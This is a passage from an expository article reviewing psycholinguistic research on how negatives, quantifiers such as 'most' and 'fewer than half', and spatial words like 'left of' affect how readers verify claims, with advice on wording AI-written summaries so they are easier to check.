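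The delay also changed the brain responses. After the short delay, the N400 was smaller for a ghost than for a lion, whether the sentence had affirmed or denied the ghost. The effect of negation began about 550 ms after the picture appeared when the delay was short, and about 250 ms after it appeared when the delay was long. Lüdtke and colleagues concluded that readers register "no" immediately but take longer to build it into the meaning of the sentence.

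But their pictures made the one-step procedure difficult. "There is no ghost" suggests an empty space in front of the tower, but none of the experiment's pictures showed one. A reader who had imagined the empty space would still have had to work out that a lion made the sentence true. This may be why true negatives remained slower than false ones after the long delay. In Tversky's experiment, where the delay was much longer and each negative had only one alternative, negation added almost no time.

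The evidence for direct understanding is strongest when the negative is useful to the reader. *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) compared useful negatives, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", with trivial ones, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". Raters considered both kinds true, but for naturalness they gave the useful kind an average of 3.9 out of 5 and the trivial kind 1.9. Another 24 people then read the sentences while electrodes recorded their brain responses. With useful negatives, words that made the sentence false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, just as in affirmative sentences. With trivial negatives, true and false words produced similar responses. The early experiments had used mostly trivial negatives, such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle".

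Scappini et al., who support the affirmative core, reply that a helpful context makes the denied situation easier to imagine, so readers could still be imagining it first, but faster.

Eye movements are harder to explain this way. Vanek, Matić Škorić and colleagues (2024), in *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing*, showed 42 Croatian speakers a broken coconut and a whole one, then blanked the screen and played "The monkey didn't break the coconut". Listeners looked more at the place where the whole coconut had been, with no sign of first favouring the broken one. This preference emerged an estimated 1.8 seconds later than the corresponding preference with affirmative sentences. Listeners can therefore be slow to work out what a negative sentence implies even when they don't consider the affirmative first. *Looks at what isn't there* reports that Croatian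 speakers listening to English as a second language also showed no sign of considering the affirmative first.

Yet in some tasks, people do activate the idea being denied. *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* describes an experiment by Dudschig and Kaup in which people followed commands such as "not right". Activity in the motor cortex briefly favoured the forbidden response before shifting to the correct one. The paper also describes an experiment in which people still did worse with negated rules after extensive practice.

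These results make it unlikely that people must always think of the affirmative first when they read a negative statement, but people often do, particularly when the statement has no context or no obvious alternative.

### From pictures to documents

None of these experiments asked people to check negative claims written by an AI system, or to search a document for evidence, so how well the timings transfer to that work is untested. There is reason to expect a negative to add much more time there, because people have to search for the evidence.

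To confirm the claim "The lease contains nothing about pets", a reader has to read all 30 pages of the lease, but one sentence about pets is enough to refute it. At a minute a page, confirming the claim takes half an hour if it is true, and refuting it takes about 15 minutes on average if it is false and the sentence could be on any page. True negatives take longer to check than false ones here as well, but the difference is minutes instead of milliseconds. A reader who accepts the claim after ten pages will miss any mention of pets in the other twenty.

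In the experiments by Lüdtke and colleagues and by Rück and colleagues, and in the Washington study, people made more mistakes on true negative sentences than on any other type, wrongly judging them false. Wang and colleagues did not find this pattern in their main experiment. If it does carry over to AI output, readers would waste time disputing correct statements that something is absent or has not happened.

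People who delay checking a negative claim may also misremember it. According to the research summarised in *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension*, people usually interpret a negated statement correctly at first but often remember it later as its affirmative counterpart. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed some researchers who put off checking until they needed the information. By then, they might have remembered a negative claim as affirmative and checked the opposite of what the model wrote.

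### One alternative or many

"The door is not open" leaves one possibility, a closed door, so the reader knows what to look for and can easily check the claim in one step. "The coat is not red" leaves every other colour, so it is simpler to check whether the coat is red and reverse the answer.

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) tested whether it matters if a negated word has a single opposite, as "guilty" has "innocent". In their study, *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, people judged whether statements were consistent with a description. Wang and colleagues report that participants relied on the affirmative core (the statement without its "not") when the negated word had no single opposite, but not when it had one.

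The number of alternatives also depends on what the reader believes is possible. In *How negation is understood*, Orenes, Beltrán and Santamaría (2014) told some listeners that a figure could be red or green, and others that it could be red, green, yellow or blue. Then they said the figure was not red. When only two colours were possible, listeners looked toward the green figure. Mende likewise found that negation added less difficulty when a number could be only black or white than when it could be any of eight colours.

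A single unexpected case can remove this advantage. "The star is not above the plus" implies that the plus is above the star only if one of them must be on top. Wang and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Kroll and Corrigan that added pictures with the two symbols side by side. Fewer participants then used the one-step procedure.

A pair of alternatives set up by an experiment may help less than a pair of natural opposites. Rück and colleagues found the interaction even though their displays often contained just two colours. Wang and colleagues used natural pairs such as "peeled" and "unpeeled" and found no reliable interaction without a question. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differed in other ways, including whether the picture came first.

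### Rewriting a negative as an affirmative

A writer can safely replace a negative claim with an affirmative one if the two are true in exactly the same circumstances. The writer can test this by looking for a case where the negative claim is true but the affirmative one is false.

| Negative claim | Possible rewrite | Safe? | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is not open | The door is closed | Yes | Nowhere |
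| The light is not red | The light is green | Only if it must be red or green | The light is amber or off |
| The soup is not hot | The soup is cold | No | The soup is lukewarm |
| The lease does not allow subletting | The lease forbids subletting | No | The lease doesn't mention subletting |
| The X-ray shows no evidence of a fracture | The bone is intact | No | The crack doesn't show on the X-ray |

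Replacing a negated word with its opposite can change the claim, even when the opposite is familiar. Fraenkel and Schul (2008) note that people may understand "not hot" as neither very hot nor very cold. There is a middle ground between hot and cold, so replacing "not hot" with "cold" makes the claim stronger.

Rewriting "No evidence of a fracture" as "The bone is intact" also changes what the claim is about. The first describes what an examination found, which a reader can check against the X-ray or the radiologist's report. The second describes the patient's body, and the same X-ray may not be enough to confirm it. The writer should keep the negative and add the details a reader needs to check it, as in "The radiologist examined two views of the wrist and saw no fracture".

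The best affirmative claim about a document often states what a specific passage says, rather than the opposite of the negative claim. Given "Clause 14 allows subletting with the landlord's written consent," the tenant knows what to look for and where. Trying to write this sentence would have required the model to find the clause, which might have revealed that its negative answer was wrong.

When a claim has to stay negative, its wording still affects how long people take to process it. Vanek and Zhang describe an early experiment in which people took about 500 ms longer over "It is not true that the dots are red" than over "It's true that the dots aren't red". "The dots aren't red" has the same meaning and is shorter than either. In another study they describe, "unhappy" took 310 ms longer than an affirmative, and "not happy" took 520 ms longer. The difference between those two is harder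 to interpret because someone who is not happy isn't necessarily unhappy.

Specific context can also make negative sentences easier to process. *The Processing of Negation and Polarity* (Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues, 2021) summarises six experiments by Albu and colleagues on the phrase "contrary to expectations". Putting the phrase before a negative sentence did not make the sentence easier to process, but stating the expectation explicitly did, and so did using the phrase after a longer story. "You asked whether the warranty covers water damage. It does not" may therefore be easier to follow than "Contrary to expectations, the warranty does not cover water damage".

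Negatives are also a natural way to point out exceptions. *Following negative search instructions* describes an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason with eight circles, one a different colour from the rest. People completed a negative sentence faster when it was about the odd circle than when it was about one of the others. So in a report on eight clinics, "Clinic 4 is not open" may be a good way to identify the only closed one. If the other seven are closed, it would be better to write "Clinic 4 is open" and describe the rest as closed.

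### When negatives pile up

Most people misread the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored," which Wason and Shuli Reich published in 1979. It seems to mean that every head injury deserves attention, but it literally means that every head injury, however trivial, can be ignored.

The structure is easier to see in the comparison sentence "No missile is too small to be banned". It means that no missile is so small that it should not be banned, so every missile should be banned, however small. By the same reasoning, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that no head injury is so trivial that it should not be ignored, so every head injury should be ignored, however trivial.

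Fewer than one in ten of Wason and Reich's participants interpreted the sentence correctly. People did better on similar sentences whose literal meaning was sensible. Even after an explanation, many still found the wrong reading more natural. The sentence contains as many as four negative elements: "no", the "not" implied by "too ... to", "trivial" (not serious) and "ignore" (not attend to). One explanation is that these overload working memory, so readers fall back on what makes sense. Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023) proposed instead that readers treat the sentence as a probable mistake and correct it to something the writer plausibly meant.

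This kind of mistake is hard to notice when checking an answer. In eye-tracking studies, readers did not slow down where the literal reading should have caused trouble. A reader may compare the sensible version with a medical guideline, find that they match, and mark the sentence "true" although its literal meaning contradicts the guideline. A more literal reader would mark it "false", even though both had read the guideline correctly.

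Removing negatives in pairs doesn't always work. "The door is not unlocked" means the door is locked, but "the patient is not unhappy" may not mean the patient is happy. With the head injury sentence, an editor first has to decide whether to preserve the literal meaning or the intended one. To preserve the intended meaning, the editor can write "Every head injury needs attention, however trivial it seems," which has no negatives for the reader to reverse.

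## Claims with "most", "few" and "fewer than half"

Many claims describe amounts, such as "most trials found an effect" or "few customers complained". Linguists call words and phrases like "most", "few" and "fewer than half" quantifiers. Some quantifiers take longer to check than others with the same meaning, and some mean different things to different readers.

Linguists call "many", "most" and "more than half" positive quantifiers. They call "few" and "fewer than half" negative quantifiers because they set an upper limit, even though neither contains the word "not". "Fewer than half" reverses the direction of inference that "more than half" allows. If more than half of the students ran fast, then more than half ran. If fewer than half ran, then fewer than half ran fast.

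### Circles in two colours

Deschamps, Agmon and colleagues (2015), in *The processing of polar quantifiers, and numerosity perception*, measured how much harder negative quantifiers make a sentence to process, using sentences that differed in almost nothing else. Seventeen people heard a sentence such as "More than half of the circles are blue" or "Less than half of the circles are yellow", then saw a picture of blue and yellow circles for 1.1 seconds. When every circle is blue or yellow, the two sentences are true of the same pictures. They also have the same number of words and take the same time to say.

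Each picture had 16 or 24 blue circles. The number of yellow circles varied in seven steps, from 4 to 46 when there were 16 blue circles and from 8 to 58 when there were 24. The circles differed in size, so people could not judge by the area each colour covered, and they did not have time to count.

People took about 140 ms longer to judge "less than half" than "more than half", measured from the moment the picture appeared. They also made more mistakes with negative quantifiers, answering correctly 83.9% of the time with "few" and 88.3% with "many". A separate group of 22 people were right 90.5% of the time with sentences such as "There are more blue circles than yellow circles" and 81.9% with sentences such as "There are fewer yellow circles than blue circles". The comparison between "more" and "fewer" is easier to interpret, because "many" and "few" have no fixed cut-off, and some of the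 "mistakes" with them may have been disagreements about what the words mean.

The original 17 people also did the task with two coloured squares separated by ">" or "<" instead of a sentence. Their speed and accuracy did not differ reliably between the two signs, possibly because the wide end of either sign faces the larger amount. Both "blue > yellow" and "yellow < blue" therefore show at a glance that there should be more blue.

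The seven ratios allowed Deschamps and colleagues to test whether the extra time depends on how close the two amounts are. They described response times with a curve:

time = B + A × e^(−(log(r/c))² / 2σ²)

Here r is the number of blue circles and c is the number of yellow ones. When the two are equal, the exponential is 1 and the time is B + A. As they move apart, the time falls toward B, and σ controls how quickly it falls. "Less than half" raised B but did not reliably change A, so it added about the same delay for 16 circles against 4, an easy comparison, as for 16 against 12. The extra errors were also spread fairly evenly across the ratios.

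This suggests that people handle the wording separately from the amounts, and that clear evidence won't reliably remove the delay caused by a negative quantifier. But a test on 17 people could miss a modest change in A. The pattern was also less clear for "many" and "few". "Few" was clearly slower on average, but the tests for a constant delay did not reach significance.

The delay remains when people don't have to estimate anything. In *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect* (2020), Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska and colleagues gave 72 people a sentence such as "Fewer than half of the gleerbs are fizzda", followed by an exact figure, such as "20% of the gleerbs are fizzda". The nonsense words kept people from using what they knew about the world. Another 56 people judged similar sentences against pictures of blue and orange dots.

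| Evidence | "More than half" | "Fewer than half" | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 926 ms, 97.7% correct | 1,110 ms, 92.3% correct | 184 ms |
| Dots | 1,655 ms, 86.9% correct | 1,913 ms, 81.8% correct | 258 ms |

With stated percentages, "fewer than half" lowered readers' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on true claims and by 3 points on false ones. The main risk is that readers reject a correct claim, as with "not" in several earlier experiments.

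### Why negative quantifiers are slower

Deschamps and colleagues doubt that the delay occurs because people are less used to the words, although that is the simplest explanation. In one large collection of web text, "more" does appear about six and a half times as often as "less", and "many" about twice as often as "few". But "more" is also much more common than "many", and people still took longer over "more than half" than over "many". In their experiment, the rarer word also came about two and a half seconds before the picture, so people had plenty of time to recognise it.

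Another explanation is that readers treat "fewer than half" as a hidden negation, meaning "not as many as half". They would then need an extra step, as in the two-step procedure for "not".

A third explanation is based on the direction of inference. In 1981 the logician Jon Barwise and the linguist Robin Cooper pointed out that a single example can confirm a positive quantifier. Finding a group of blue circles that makes up more than half of the total confirms that more than half are blue. A small group of yellow circles doesn't confirm that fewer than half are yellow, because there may be more yellow circles elsewhere. This explanation predicts that larger displays take longer to check, but Deschamps and colleagues found no such effect. It also fits poorly with "fewer yellow circles than blue circles", which people can check by comparing the two colours.

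The remaining explanation is pragmatic, based on how people normally use the words. "Few" suggests that someone expected more. It also draws attention to the senators who stayed away in "Few senators came. Their absence was noted", which is why that makes sense while "A few senators came. Their absence was noted" sounds odd. When nobody expected more, a negative quantifier is a strange choice, and readers may need time to make sense of it. But this doesn't easily explain why people were slower with "fewer yellow circles than blue" than with "more blue circles than yellow", since both describe a shortage of yellow.

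*Measuring the cognitive cost of downward monotonicity by controlling for negative polarity* (Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky, 2019) separated the effect of negative words from the effect of reversed inferences by using phrases such as "a small proportion". "Small" is the negative counterpart of "large", but "a small proportion" doesn't reverse inferences as "fewer than half" does. People were slower with negative adjectives than with positive ones, and the difference between negative and positive quantifiers was even larger, so both factors seem to add time.

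Schlotterbeck and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method, using a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a limit for "true" or "false". An extra step should lengthen the time spent outside the decision, on tasks such as taking in the evidence and pressing the key. If the difficulty is pragmatic, people should gather evidence more slowly. Schlotterbeck and colleagues found both effects. The time outside the decision was 34 ms longer for "fewer than half" with percentages and 43 ms longer with dots, less than a fifth of the total delay in each task, so most of the delay arose in the decision itself. They acknowledge that others could dispute the link between each part of the model and each explanation.

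*Testing two-step models of negative quantification* (Ramotowska, Archambeau and colleagues, 2024) found no extra processing step for "fewer than half" compared with "more than half". The data came from 21 people who saw a picture and then read a German sentence one word at a time while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain signals. For both phrases, the researchers estimated that the signals contained nine processing stages in the 800 ms after the quantifier appeared and eleven between the colour word and the response. People were still slower with "fewer than half", and one of the eleven stages, which may be when they compared the sentence with the picture, lasted longer.

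Ramotowska and colleagues suggest that people remember a picture by its larger group, for example as "mostly blue". They would then be able to guess how "More than half of the dots are ..." will end, but would have to recall the smaller group for "Fewer than half of the dots are ...". This explanation fits an experiment that shows the evidence first, but someone checking an AI system's answer usually reads the claim first, as people did in the experiments by Schlotterbeck and by Deschamps. The Ramotowska experiment also had fewer trials than usual for its method in the part that covered the response, and people often missed the response deadline, especially with "fewer than half".

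The results are compatible if "fewer than half" makes existing steps longer without adding a new one. Whatever the cause, a writer can often fix the problem by naming the larger group. "More than half of the clinics reopened" can replace "fewer than half of the clinics stayed shut" if every clinic did one or the other. If some clinics moved or merged instead, one claim can be true and the other false.

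### When readers disagree about "most"

Suppose a model summarises a review of 40 medical trials by writing "Most of the 40 trials found an effect", and 23 of them (57.5%) did. Two people check the claim, and both correctly count 23. One marks it true, and the other marks it false because she takes "most" to mean a clear majority.

*Most quantifiers have many meanings* (Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such differences are. The analysis covered the answers of 71 people who had judged five quantifiers, 50 times each, against stated percentages from 1% to 99%, excluding 50%. This was almost certainly the same experiment as Schlotterbeck's percentage task, because the ages, numbers and nonsense words match so closely. The two analyses are therefore not independent evidence.

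For each person and quantifier, they estimated three numbers. The threshold, β, is the share at which the person switches between "false" and "true". Vagueness, α, describes how gradual the switch is. Response error, γ, is the chance of giving the wrong answer by mistake, however clear the case. For a positive quantifier and a stated share x, the probability that the person answers "true" is:

P(true) = γ + (1 − 2γ) / (1 + e^(−(x − β)/α))

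This value is close to γ far below the threshold and close to 1 − γ far above it. For "few" and "fewer than half", it is close to 1 − γ far below the threshold and close to γ far above it. The table gives the averages.

| Quantifier | Threshold | Vagueness (percentage points) | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 39.7% | 1.6 | 6.2% |
| Many | 43.9% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| Fewer than half | 49.4% | 0.2 | 7.4% |
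| More than half | 50.1% | 0.1 | 4.2% |
| Most | 52.9% | 0.9 | 4.7% |

The two problems show up in different columns. People make more slips with "fewer than half", even though its meaning is precise. They make few slips with "most", but the average threshold of 52.9% hides how much the threshold varies from person to person. The researchers sorted people into four groups with similar thresholds. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the 40 trials, using each group's average threshold and the overall averages for vagueness and response error.

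| People in group | "Few" (below) | "Many" (above) | "Most" (above) | Predicted "true" answers to "most" at 57.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44.6% | 48.8% | 50.5% | 95% |
| 25 | 36.2% | 39.3% | 51.1% | 95% |
| 6 | 34.5% | 21.5% | 55.9% | 82% |
| 10 | 36.5% | 53.7% | 62.1% | 5% |

The largest group would accept "most" for 21 or more trials out of 40, and the group of ten only for 25 or more, so they would disagree about any result from 21 to 24. An experimenter who defines "most" as "more than half" would count the second group's rejections in that range as false alarms, and would conclude that these readers are worse at telling true claims from false ones. An organisation that measures its reviewers by how often they agree could also mistake a different definition of "most" for poor judgement.

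"Many" and "few" are even less reliable. The group of six counts 30% as both "many" and "few". The group of ten counts 45% as neither, so a reader in that group can reject "many trials found an effect" without implying that few did.

The groups are small, and Ramotowska and colleagues used them to help interpret the differences, not to establish how many types of reader there are. The nonsense words also removed the context that people normally use. Heim, McMillan and colleagues (2015) point out in *If so many are "few," how few are "many"?* that five lions may be many, while "many ants" probably means hundreds or thousands. Context could make readers agree more, or it could add disagreement if they expect different numbers of lions.

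### Do people keep the same thresholds?

If a person's threshold for "most" changed from day to day, the differences between readers might be little more than noise. Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, reanalysed the answers of 63 people who had done the percentage task twice, about two weeks apart. The average threshold moved from 50% to 51% for "most", from 45% to 46% for "many" and from 52% to 51% for "few". (Their model puts the threshold where a person's answers start to change, instead of halfway through the change, so these figures are not comparable with the ones above.)

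Sarafoglou and colleagues concluded that meanings change over time, whereas the researchers who collected the data had concluded that thresholds were stable. The data overwhelmingly favoured a model that allowed changes over one in which thresholds, vagueness and response error all stayed exactly the same. But even small shifts are enough to rule out the second model. For a writer, the more useful finding is that people's thresholds for "most" in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.92. Someone who wants a clear majority before accepting "most" will probably still want one two weeks later.

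The analysis also indicated that each person keeps the quantifiers in the same order, for instance with "many" below "most". This result was less certain because it reversed when the researchers started by assuming a narrower range of plausible values.

Thresholds can shift quickly when someone corrects the reader. Heim and colleagues showed 21 people pictures of yellow and blue circles and awarded points for accepting "many" whenever at least 40% were yellow. After 162 rounds, people accepted "many" at 40% more often than before. They also accepted "few" at 40% less often, although "few" had not come up during the training. In a second experiment, training on "few" changed how people used "many". People who regularly read one model's summaries might similarly pick up its use of "many", but the experiments used explicit rewards, which ordinary reading doesn't provide, and tested people right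 after training.

How precisely people apply a quantifier also depends on the kind of evidence. Sarafoglou and colleagues had 178 people judge the same quantifiers against stated percentages and against pictures of 432 coloured dots, in sessions about a week apart. With percentages, "more than half" had a threshold of 50% and almost no vagueness. With dots, its threshold fell to 39%, and it became as vague as "many" and "few". People presumably still knew what "more than half" means but could not judge the share of dots precisely. An exact phrase therefore helps most when the reader can get an exact figure from the evidence. Someone who checks "more than half of the cells are damaged" by glancing at a microscope image may do no better than if the claim had said "many".

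### Two ways to count a majority

Readers for whom "most" and "more than half" have the same threshold may still check them differently. If A is the set of trials and B the set of studies that found an effect, there are two ways to write the condition for a majority:

|A ∩ B| > |A − B|, or 23 > 17

|A ∩ B| > ½ |A|, or 23 > 20

The first condition compares the number of trials that found an effect with the number that did not, and the second compares it with half of the total. The two conditions are always both true or both false. The linguist Martin Hackl argued in 2009 that the first is closer to the meaning of "most" and the second to "more than half", and that people check the two phrases accordingly. For "most", a reader can keep a running score, adding one for each trial with an effect and subtracting one for each trial without, which gives plus six in the example. For "more than half",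 the reader also needs the total.

Hackl tested this by having people press a key to uncover rows of coloured dots a few at a time. Overall, people were about equally fast and accurate with "most" and "more than half", but with "more than half" they spent longer on the screens before the answer became clear. This fits the idea of a running score, because each screen made it easy to see which colour was ahead and hard to work out half of the total.

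In 2009 Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues tested whether people check "most" by another method, pairing each dot of one colour with a dot of the other and seeing which colour has some left over. People did not use pairing, even when the layout made it easy. They seemed to estimate the total and the number in the target colour, subtract to find the number of other dots, and compare the two colours. The researchers concluded that people lean toward methods that closely follow the meaning of the sentence. If so, a writer who arranges evidence to suit a quick method can't assume that readers will use that method.

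The link between a phrase and the method people use to check it now looks weaker than Hackl proposed. Talmina, Kochari and Szymanik, in *Quantifiers and verification strategies*, repeated his experiment with scattered dots instead of rows. People were again slower with "more than half", this time overall. One screen in each trial gave the target colour a clear lead, which should have especially helped anyone keeping a running score for "most". But the difference between the phrases was no larger on that screen than on the others.

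Talmina and colleagues also found that people varied widely in how long they spent on the first screen, which showed only the outlines of the dots. Five people averaged more than two seconds, perhaps because they were counting the total, 19 averaged under a second and probably relied on estimates, and nine fell in between. The researchers formed these groups after seeing the data, so the grouping needs to be tested in a new experiment. The researchers suggest that people can check each phrase in several ways, and that their choice depends on the task and on how much they can hold in memory. Neither of Hackl's formulas describes the ten readers who needed about 62% before they accepted "most".

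### Writing "23 of 40"

The claim "23 of the 40 trials found an effect" avoids disagreement about what "most" means. A reader who thinks 57.5% is too small a majority to count as "most" can still mark the claim true. The count also gives the total, so the reader can notice if the review included 45 trials and the model left out five.

An exact count is a stricter claim than "more than half". "More than half of the 40 trials found an effect" is true for any number from 21 to 40, while "23 of 40" is true only for 23. If a model miscounts by one, its exact claim is false even though the looser wording would have been true. This strictness is useful if the reader needs the exact number, but a nuisance if only the majority matters.

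An exact count such as "23 of 40" can also take slightly more work to confirm than "more than half". If the review doesn't state how many trials found an effect, a reader checking "more than half" can stop at the 21st trial with an effect, while a reader checking "23 of 40" has to go through all 40. If 23 trials found an effect and the trials are in random order, the first reader stops after about 36 on average, only about four fewer. If 35 trials had found an effect, the first reader could stop after about 24. When the review does state the number, the reader only has to find it and compare it with the claim, which is much quicker than counting.

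Symbols are a less certain improvement. Deschamps and colleagues found that people were no slower with "<" than with ">" when the symbol stood between two colours, and they mention a small earlier test in which "<2" was no slower than ">2". Neither result shows that readers would check "<50% of trials found an effect" faster than "fewer than half of trials found an effect", since a reader may silently turn the symbol back into words. Giving both counts, as in "23 trials found an effect and 17 did not", avoids this problem. The reader can see which group is larger without working out half of 40, and can check that the counts add up to the total.

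## Claims about where things are

A photograph shows a parked car facing the camera, with a bicycle near the left edge of the picture. An AI model writes, "The bicycle is to the left of the car." This is true from the camera's position, but someone in the driver's seat would have the bicycle on their right. Two people who both see the picture clearly can therefore disagree about whether the claim is true.

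The sentence gives the car as the point of reference, but it doesn't specify whose left the writer means or how far an object can be from directly left and still count. A reader needs to know all three to check the claim.

### Whose left?

A frame of reference is the system of directions behind a word such as "left" or "above". Theorists distinguish three kinds, as Taylor and Tversky explain in *Perspective in spatial descriptions*. In a viewer-centred frame, "left" means the viewer's left. An object-centred frame uses the reference object's own sides, which works for a car or a chair but not for a ball. An environment-centred frame uses something outside both the viewer and the object, such as gravity, the walls of a room or the points of the compass.

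The three frames usually give the same direction for "above" because people and objects are mostly upright. Carlson (1991), in *Preferences among reference systems in the use of the spatial term above*, turned objects 90 degrees so that the frames gave different directions. One picture showed a car hanging nose-down from a crane. Each picture also contained a fly, and 288 students rated sentences such as "The fly is above the donkey" from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 5 (perfectly acceptable).

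| Object | Position of the fly | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Above the object | 4.86 |
| Turned 90 degrees | Above it according to gravity | 4.51 |
| Turned 90 degrees | Next to the object's own top | 1.76 |
| Upright | To one side | 1.60 |

The students clearly preferred the meaning based on gravity. They rated a fly at the object's own top slightly higher than one in a plainly wrong position, but this difference was reliable across students and not across pictures. In later experiments, Carlson had people tilt their heads or bodies so that their own "up" no longer matched gravity's, and they still favoured gravity. In 1993 Carlson, by then publishing as Carlson-Radvansky, and David Irwin reported that people's use of "above" depended on how many of the frames supported it.

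Gravity doesn't determine left and right, so people have less basis for agreeing on them. Carlson describes a study by Willem Levelt in which people described coloured circles arranged along paths. When Levelt could tell which frame they were using, it was the viewer's about two thirds of the time. Robinette, Feist and Kalish write in *Framed* that English speakers also generally use the viewer's frame for objects on a table, but sometimes switch to the object's.

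The rest of a sentence can change how people interpret a phrase like "in front of". In another study Carlson describes, Cox and Isard asked children to put a doll "in front of" a toy car that faced away from them. The children tended to put it by the car's own front. When the instruction also asked them to pretend to photograph the doll in front of the car, they were split between putting it there and putting it between themselves and the car.

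A writer can avoid the problem by naming the frame. "The bicycle is on the left side of the picture" has only one reading.

### How far to the left?

Suppose the bicycle is on a balcony, to the left of the car but well above it. In 1996 Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler proposed that people judge such cases by fitting a "spatial template" around the reference object. The template for "above" has a good region directly over the object, an acceptable region that is higher but off to one side, and an unacceptable region everywhere else. An object diagonally up and to the left can therefore be an acceptable example of both "above" and "left of" without being a good example of either.

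Other objects in the picture may also matter. The linguist Annette Herskovits argued that a speaker would not describe a lamp as "above the table" if it hung off to one side and something else hung directly over the table. A listener would look at the wrong object.

Readers who have to answer "true" or "false" must draw a line somewhere in the acceptable region, and they may draw it in different places. As with "most", a reader who uses a stricter definition can then seem to have judged poorly. A more specific claim, such as "above the car and to its left in the picture", leaves less room for disagreement.

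### Which object to start from

Roth and Franconeri point out that people tend to describe small, movable objects in relation to large, immobile ones. "The bicycle is near the house" sounds natural, while "the house is near the bicycle" sounds odd, although the distance is the same. In 1974 Clark and Chase argued that a picture can also suggest which object to describe in relation to which. On their theory, a claim that reverses the suggested roles creates a mismatch and should take longer to check.

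The best starting point also depends on what the reader is trying to find. In Clark (1972), *Difficulties People Have in Answering the Question "Where Is It?"*, 12 students read a sentence such as "Blue is higher than pink" beside a single coloured line, in this case pink. They pressed one of two buttons to show whether the missing line belonged above or below it. Students were 215 ms faster when the missing line was the subject of the sentence. Clark argues that they silently asked "Where is the blue line?", which "Blue is higher than pink" answers directly, whereas "Pink is lower than blue" tells them where the pink line is, which they can already see.

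The table shows four ways to tell someone who can see the pink line to put the blue line above it. The figures are Clark's averages across these sentences about height and equivalent ones with "better" and "worse".

| Instruction | Response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blue is higher than pink | 2,120 ms | 1% |
| Pink is lower than blue | 2,508 ms | 2% |
| Pink isn't as high as blue | 3,123 ms | 7% |
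| Blue isn't as low as pink | 3,189 ms | 3% |

The slowest wording took about a second longer than the fastest, mostly because of the negative. The students were placing a line rather than judging whether a claim was true, so the exact times may not carry over to checking claims. But someone who has found the pacemaker on an X-ray and is looking for a small nodule is in a similar position, so "the nodule is above the pacemaker" should help them more than "the pacemaker is below the nodule".

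### Why left and right take longer

People are generally slower to judge left and right than up and down. One explanation is that horizontal differences are harder to perceive, perhaps because the body is roughly symmetrical from left to right. Another is that the words "left" and "right" are difficult. Sholl and Egeth (1981), in *Right-left confusion in the adult*, separated the two explanations by using compass directions and turning the map.

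Twelve students saw N, S, E or W in the middle of a circle, with the numbers 1 and 2 on opposite sides of the letter. They had to name the number in the direction given by the letter. In one session north was at the top, as usual. In the other, Sholl and Egeth rotated the map 90 degrees clockwise, so north was on the right and east at the bottom.

| Map | North and south | East and west |
|---|---|---|
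| North at the top | 735 ms (vertical) | 767 ms (horizontal) |
| North on the right | 748 ms (horizontal) | 819 ms (vertical) |

Students were still faster with "north" and "south" after the map was turned, by 51 ms on average over the two sessions. If horizontal differences were the problem, that pair should have become the slower one. Students made mistakes on about 1.3% of the trials with "north" and "south", compared with about 3.5% of those with "east" and "west". A second group of 12, who used a map turned the other way, showed a similar difference of 60.5 ms. In later experiments, Sholl and Egeth found that people had extra trouble distinguishing left from right in mirror images only when the task used direction words. This suggests that pointing could be easier to follow than writing "left" or "right".

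The delay is small, however. In *Visual and Verbal Processes in Right-Left Confusion*, Tagami and Imaizumi (2021) had students name the direction of an arrow, or press the arrow key that matched a written direction. Among the 38 students they analysed, left and right took only 1 to 4% longer than up and down on average. "Up" was faster than the other three directions, but "down" was not clearly faster than left or right. All the students were women, recruited because earlier research had found women more prone to left-right confusion, so the delay might be even smaller in a mixed group.

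Taking someone else's point of view seems to cause more trouble than the words "left" and "right" alone. Tagami and Imaizumi asked 98 women how much they agreed with statements about left-right difficulties. Agreement averaged 1.94 out of 5 for difficulty raising the correct hand when told to, 2.65 for judging the left or right hand of a person facing them, and 2.82 for judging their own body in a mirror. *The Impact of Handedness, Sex, and Cognitive Abilities on Left–Right Discrimination* reports that a figure's orientation also affects response times. Figures seen from behind are probably easier to judge because the viewer doesn't have to rotate them mentally, which is usually necessary for figures seen from the front.

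PsyPost's *Why some people have trouble telling left from right* describes research in which many students thought they were good at telling right from left but did poorly on an objective test. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they will notice when an AI has mixed up left and right.

### Telling the reader where to look

Location words can save much more time during a search than "left" and "right" add to a judgment. In *When more is more*, Rehrig, Cullimore and colleagues (2021) asked people to find an object in a photograph of a scene such as a kitchen or office while a camera tracked their eyes. Each scene contained only one object of the target's kind, so "Find the lamp" was enough to identify it. Some instructions added its colour, and others its location. The first experiment gave the location as a quarter of the picture, such as "on the upper left", and the second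 gave it in relation to another object, such as "on the shelf". Each experiment had 48 participants.

Rehrig and colleagues separately measured scanning time, from the first eye movement until the person looked at the object, and verification time, from then until the person pressed a button.

| Instruction | Scanning time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: object only | 928 ms | 752 ms |
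| Experiment 1: with colour | 779 ms | 776 ms |
| Experiment 1: with quarter of the picture | 402 ms | 681 ms |
| Experiment 2: object only | 759 ms | 812 ms |
| Experiment 2: with colour | 745 ms | 762 ms |
| Experiment 2: with nearby object | 717 ms | 780 ms |

Naming the quarter of the picture cut average scanning time by more than half. The true saving may be larger, because the analysis excluded 61 trials in which people looked straight at the object, all of which had a location in the instruction. No difference in verification time was reliable in either experiment. Once people were looking at the lamp, knowing it should be on the upper left did not reliably help them confirm that it was a lamp.

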